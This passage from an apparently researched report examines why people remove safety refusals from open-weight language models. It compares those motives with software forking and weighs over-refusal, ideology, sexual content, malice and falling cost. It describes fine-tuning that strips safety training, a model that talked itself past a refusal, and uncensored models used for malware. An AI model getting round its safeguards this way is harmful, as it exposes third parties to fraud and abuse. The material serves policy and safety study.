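The last column of the table rates the evidence that people in these roles have the motive at all. No source measures how common any of the eight motives is.

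| Motive | Who holds it | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for a blocked task | End users | Security staff and students whose legitimate requests models refused | Strong that refusals block work, weak that people then turn to uncensored models |
| Control over one's own system | Producers, end users | Hartford's essay, Weidmann's interviews, and remarks that Lee and colleagues collected | Moderate, because Weidmann's conduct broadly matched his words |
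| Creative or sexual content | End users, website operators, some producers | Roleplay sites and model descriptions that Lin and colleagues studied | Strong for users, moderate for producers |
| Research and security testing | End users, companies that sell to them | Security tools that 10a Labs found on GitHub | Moderate, because attackers can use the same tools |
| Political or cultural disagreement | A few producers | Perplexity's description of R1 1776 | Strong for Perplexity, weak for others |
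| Income | Companies, a few producers | Venice.ai's commission | Strong for companies, weak for individuals |
| Curiosity and standing | Prolific producers, redistributors | One account's work on 72 families of models in 79 days | Moderate, but inferred from conduct |
| Intent to harm | Some end users and application developers | Listings on criminal forums | Strong that such users exist, weak for producers |

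Evidence of motive is generally better for users than for producers. Paying for an erotic chatbot shows what a user wants, but a person who uploads one uncensored model without a description could belong in any of the eight rows.

Even what users download can give a false impression of their motives. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* points out that people who republish models on Hugging Face don't always require the login that the original developer does, so users can download these copies without anyone tracking them. Someone who picks a modified Llama because Meta makes people apply for the original may not care whether the model refuses requests.

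Discussions on r/LocalLLaMA give some idea of how members gain standing. One member released a fine-tuned model, WizardVicunaLM, but could not afford to train larger versions. Other members asked for them, and several donated the computing power. Lee and colleagues also found that members warmly thanked people who shared useful tools, data and test results. Most of this work was unrelated to refusals, but a maker of uncensored models could expect a similar welcome.

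Some members earned money by selling fine-tuned models or installing systems for businesses, but the market for uncensored models looks small. In October 2025 Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, and found one uncensored model among 529. His check missed companies like Venice that sell through their own sites. Still, few individual makers could have expected to earn much from uncensored models.

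### Where the fork motives fit

A programmer who forks a project because its maintainers reject a feature has much the same complaint as a novelist whose model won't write a murder scene, since both need something the upstream developer won't provide. Lee and colleagues cite the economist Eric von Hippel's account of open-source software, in which users innovate when they badly need a solution, are willing to publish it, and can share it cheaply. This account fits a producer who modifies one model that annoys them and uploads the result.

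The technical category of fork motives covers blocked tasks, creative content and security research. It would also cover fraud, since a fraudster wants a function that the developer has refused to supply. Such a broad category causes few problems in software, where maintainers usually reject a feature because it is out of scope or hard to maintain. For models, grouping novelists with fraudsters hides the difference that matters most to other people, which is whether the modified model will be used to harm them.

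The disputes over governance that lead to software forks correspond to the wish for control over models. Members of r/LocalLLaMA who were asked what they wanted from a future version of Google's Gemma suggested looser content filters and support for more languages. People make similar requests of a software project's maintainers before they fork it. Weidmann's complaint was more purely about governance, since he objected more to how few companies made the decisions than to any one decision.

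Software contributors have more bargaining power than people who modify models, though. Zhou and colleagues describe how the threat of a fork can make project leaders deal with complaints they might otherwise ignore. Those leaders could lose the people who write their code. A company that trained its model with its own staff doesn't lose any of that staff when a stranger publishes an uncensored version. Public criticism can still work, as when Meta withdrew the instructions that had caused many of Llama 2's refusals.

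The commercial category most closely matches the reasons people fork software. Venice wanted a version of Mistral's model that suited its business, much as Apple wanted a browser engine that suited its own. Perplexity partly fits this category, since it needed a search product that would answer questions about Taiwan.

R1 1776 also resembles a legal fork, but political disagreement is the better label. Zhou and colleagues mention that developers can use hard forks to maintain separate versions for different jurisdictions, for instance when laws on encryption change. DeepSeek works under Chinese rules, and Perplexity made a version of DeepSeek's model for people who don't live under them. But no law required Perplexity to change the model, and Perplexity described the original's answers as propaganda.

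Personal motives for forking software hardly apply to removing safeguards. OpenBSD began with a quarrel inside a team, whereas people who remove safeguards have rarely worked with the developers whose models they modify. Curiosity is a motive for modifying models but is not one of the six fork motives. The closest match is the small group of experimental forks that Robles and González-Barahona counted separately.

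### Where they do not fit

Discontinuation of the original program is the second most common reason among the forks on Wikipedia, but it is almost irrelevant to safeguard removal. People revive an abandoned program because other software changes around it and somebody has to keep it working. A downloaded model needs much less upkeep and can remain usable long after its developer has abandoned it. People who modify models also prefer new ones to abandoned ones. A company may withdraw a hosted model that people depend on, but that is a reason to download an open-weight model, with or without its safeguards.

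Hardly anyone merges an uncensored model back into the original, and software forkers seldom merge their work either. About half the maintainers whom Businge and colleagues surveyed said they had never discussed their project's direction with the original's developers. The same paper cites earlier research in which only about 11% of 10,979 pairs of projects had exchanged any code. Software forkers, however, could have merged their work and sometimes hoped to. A model's developer added the safety training on purpose and would have no reason to accept its removal, so a wish to contribute to the original doesn't explain why people remove it.

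The work involved differs even more. According to WYSU, removing a model's safeguards with Weidmann's tool can take a few minutes, and one person can then publish the result and never touch it again. A fork of a large program needs people and money for years. Members of r/LocalLLaMA have done that kind of work too, including one who forked llama.cpp, a program for running models at home, to create a more stable version called KoboldCpp. Someone can uncensor a model out of brief annoyance or because they have a free evening, but they need a lasting reason to take on a project like KoboldCpp.

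Most uncensored models would not meet Robles and González-Barahona's test for a software fork, because they have no website or developer community of their own. They are closer to what the same researchers call a "mod", an improvement that enthusiasts make to existing software, most often a computer game, and that runs only if the user has the original. An adapter fits this definition exactly. A complete modified model runs without the original, but its maker may well have more in common with a game modder than with the founders of LibreOffice.

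### Comparison with forks that remove a feature

Forks that remove something, such as Ungoogled Chromium, resemble safeguard removal when a refusal protects only the developer or nobody at all. The comparison fails for refusals that protect other people. Removing Google's web services from a browser deprives Google of some data and leaves other people unaffected, but removing a model's refusal to help with a poisoning takes protection away from the victim, who had no say in the matter. A closer comparison would be engine software with its emission controls removed, which might please the driver but exposes everyone else to the exhaust. The surveys of software forks do not seem to include anything similar.

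Removing a model's safeguards can put strangers at risk, and this affects how people explain why they do it. A developer who takes usage reporting out of a code editor hardly needs to defend the change, but the maker of an uncensored model has to explain why the benefits justify the risk. Makers are therefore likely to emphasise freedom and research, even when they mainly wanted to see whether the method worked. Their motives aren't necessarily worse than the developer's, since they may be thinking only about the refusals that annoyed them.

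### Three examples

Researchers have found it hard to classify even ordinary forks. Zhou and colleagues write that the difference between social and hard forks is "primarily one of intention", and that they could not place some projects without more information. Businge and colleagues classed one fork's motive as legal, although its maker wanted to keep an outside testing service away from customers' private code. They gave the same label to a fork that began when a project's founders returned after several years, removed the maintainers and closed the source. Another reader could reasonably call the second case a governance dispute. The six researchers settled such questions by discussion, and anyone classifying uncensored models would have to do the same.

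Venice commissioned an uncensored model from Hartford because it wanted a product to sell, so its motive was income. Hartford's motive is harder to classify. One researcher might choose income, because the model would not exist without a client. Another might choose control, because Hartford had published uncensored models and a defence of them long before Venice hired him. Both classifications fit the evidence, since income explains why he made this model and control explains why he makes such models at all. Researchers would therefore have to decide in advance which of these they wanted to explain.

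Later uses of the model would not show what Hartford intended. 10a Labs found 77 projects on GitHub that use either the commissioned model or Venice's paid service, including coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT. Someone classifying his motive from these projects would conclude that he intended harm if they looked at the WormGPT imitation, or that he wanted to help programmers if they looked at the coding assistants.

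Automated compressed copies are also hard to classify. The largest redistributor converts models on request, and software does much of the work. Compressing a model that already lacks safeguards doesn't remove any, so strictly speaking the account's owners have no motive for removing safeguards. They still have a reason for publishing the copies, which may be to serve an audience and earn its thanks. One coder might record only that reason, while another might object that the owners have published nearly 3,000 compressed copies of uncensored models and could have declined to, so they must at least approve of them.

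Other redistributors are easier to classify. 10a Labs reports that a community of about 4,000 members converts models for Apple computers and that a three-person team runs an automated conversion service. Both groups seem to be interested in converting formats rather than removing refusals. The nearest software equivalent to these copies is what Robles and González-Barahona call a derivation, a new system that stays compatible with the one it came from, as versions of Linux do. The two researchers did not count derivations as forks.

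The third example is a specialist model that lost some refusals during training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes s1.1-7B, a model given harmless training in reasoning. When someone asked it how to create a website promoting white supremacy, its written reasoning began with the point that promoting hate is illegal in many places. Next came the possibility that the user was curious or writing a story, and finally a proposal for a mock website for education or satire. The researchers restored the model's safe behaviour, which suggests that the reasoning training had weakened the earlier safety training without erasing it. Two coders who knew how the model was trained should agree that this is incidental safety loss.

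Observers could not tell from a model's answers alone whether someone had weakened its safety training on purpose. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues deliberately trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples. It then responded to requests it had previously refused, including one for websites selling unlicensed guns. A model weakened by accident might answer in the same way.

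The coders would disagree about some models even if they knew everything about the training. For example, Lin and colleagues count Nous-Capybara as uncensored. Its makers started from a Mistral model that had no moderation mechanisms and trained it on three datasets from which someone had deliberately removed material that teaches a model to refuse. One coder could say that the makers removed no safeguards because the parent model had none. Another could reply that they showed the same intention by choosing data that would keep the model from learning to refuse. But the makers may have chosen the datasets for their quality, since stock refusals make dull training examples.

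The coder who leaves Nous-Capybara out is right on a strict reading of safeguard removal, though the one who includes it may understand its makers better. A study of motives could reasonably include such models if it reported them separately.

### What drives safeguard removal

Over-refusal, ideology, sexual content, malice and falling cost could each explain why people remove safeguards. Falling cost is an enabling condition rather than a motive, but it is an alternative explanation for why there are now so many uncensored models. If one of the five were the main cause, there should be recognisable evidence of it.

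| Explanation | When removal should increase | Which models people should modify | How people should use the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | When models refuse more harmless requests | The strictest | Legitimate work that other models refuse |
| Ideology | When developers or governments tighten control | Those whose values the producer rejects | Contested political and cultural subjects |
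| Sexual content | When chatbot services restrict it | Those that write fiction well | Roleplay and stories |
| Malice | When open models become useful for crime | The most capable at code or deception | Hacking, fraud and abuse |
| Falling cost | When removal becomes easier | Popular, small and well-documented ones | Anything, including very little |

Over-refusal explains why some people want an uncensored model, but it doesn't match when these models spread or which models producers choose to modify. Mistaken refusals have fallen considerably on the older tests since 2023, while the number of uncensored models has kept growing. Producers have also turned increasingly to Qwen, which refuses few harmless requests. And about one in six of the applications on GitHub processes documents, which ordinary models rarely refuse to do. Many more people now use open models, so even a lower rate of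 mistaken refusals might annoy more people in total, but that wouldn't explain why the number of uncensored models rose so suddenly in late 2025.

Ideology better explains the producers who started early. 10a Labs describes one who had been removing refusals since January 2024, nearly two years before the automated tool appeared, when the work required much more skill. Conviction could explain that persistence, but so could enjoyment. The choice of models gives ideology little support. Over the whole period, 57% of the modified models came from Western families and 38% from Chinese ones. The small rise in compliance with requests involving bias and stereotypes is also slight evidence against ideology.

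How people use the models is much better evidence that sexual content is a motive than when the models were published. Roleplay dominates the websites and appears in the descriptions of about 30% of the models that Lin and colleagues identified. The surge in uncensored models began in November 2025, the month after Character.AI announced its ban on under-18s, but few of the people who publish models are likely to have been banned teenagers, and more than half of November's models came from a tool that had only just appeared.

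The demand for erotica probably accounts for many of the models that people fine-tune for roleplay, and for fewer of those that they only abliterate. Someone who wants good erotica needs a model that can write it well, and removing a model's refusals doesn't add that ability. The sexual chatbot with the most stars on GitHub runs a model that its maker trained specifically to write explicit material. No study has compared how well the base models write fiction, so that part of the prediction is untested.

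Malice explains few of the visible models. Only 178 of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs connected with safeguard removal were training datasets it classed as malicious, and only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. These figures are a minimum, because criminals hide what they do. Producers also favour small models that run on a laptop, while a serious attacker would probably want something stronger. Security researchers told NPR that the most advanced closed models may still give defenders an advantage over attackers who rely on open weights. Even if many users were criminals, they would not need thousands of models, because one good uncensored version of each base model would serve them all.

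The same is true of novelists and security testers, which weakens every explanation based on users' needs. Llama models account for about 30% of the uncensored models and copies whose origins are known. If the same share applies to the 3,471 originals, people have removed safeguards from Llama models about 1,000 times. Meta's page on Hugging Face listed only 70 Llama models in 2025, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*. Some producers started from other people's fine-tuned versions, which may have had special uses, and others may have thought the existing uncensored versions were poor. Still, users' needs don't easily explain an average of about 14 uncensored versions for each of Meta's models. That average is easier to explain if producers enjoy the work or want a version with their own name on it.

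A drop in the effort required fits the timing best, because output jumped in the same month that people began using the automated tool. It also fits the fact that producers used the well-documented Qwen models more and Phi less over time. Programmers also published more applications, rising from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and 10a Labs links the acceleration to easier installation through Ollama.

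However, people do not remove a model's safeguards merely because it is easy. The automated tool's users tended to publish models repeatedly, which suggests that they were motivated more by curiosity and status than by a task the original model had refused. Neither curiosity nor the desire for status has to be very strong when each extra model takes a few minutes.

Ideology may have had its largest effect indirectly. If Weidmann wrote his tool out of political conviction, as he said, then that conviction made the work easier for hundreds of other producers, who did not have to share it and could act on much weaker motives.
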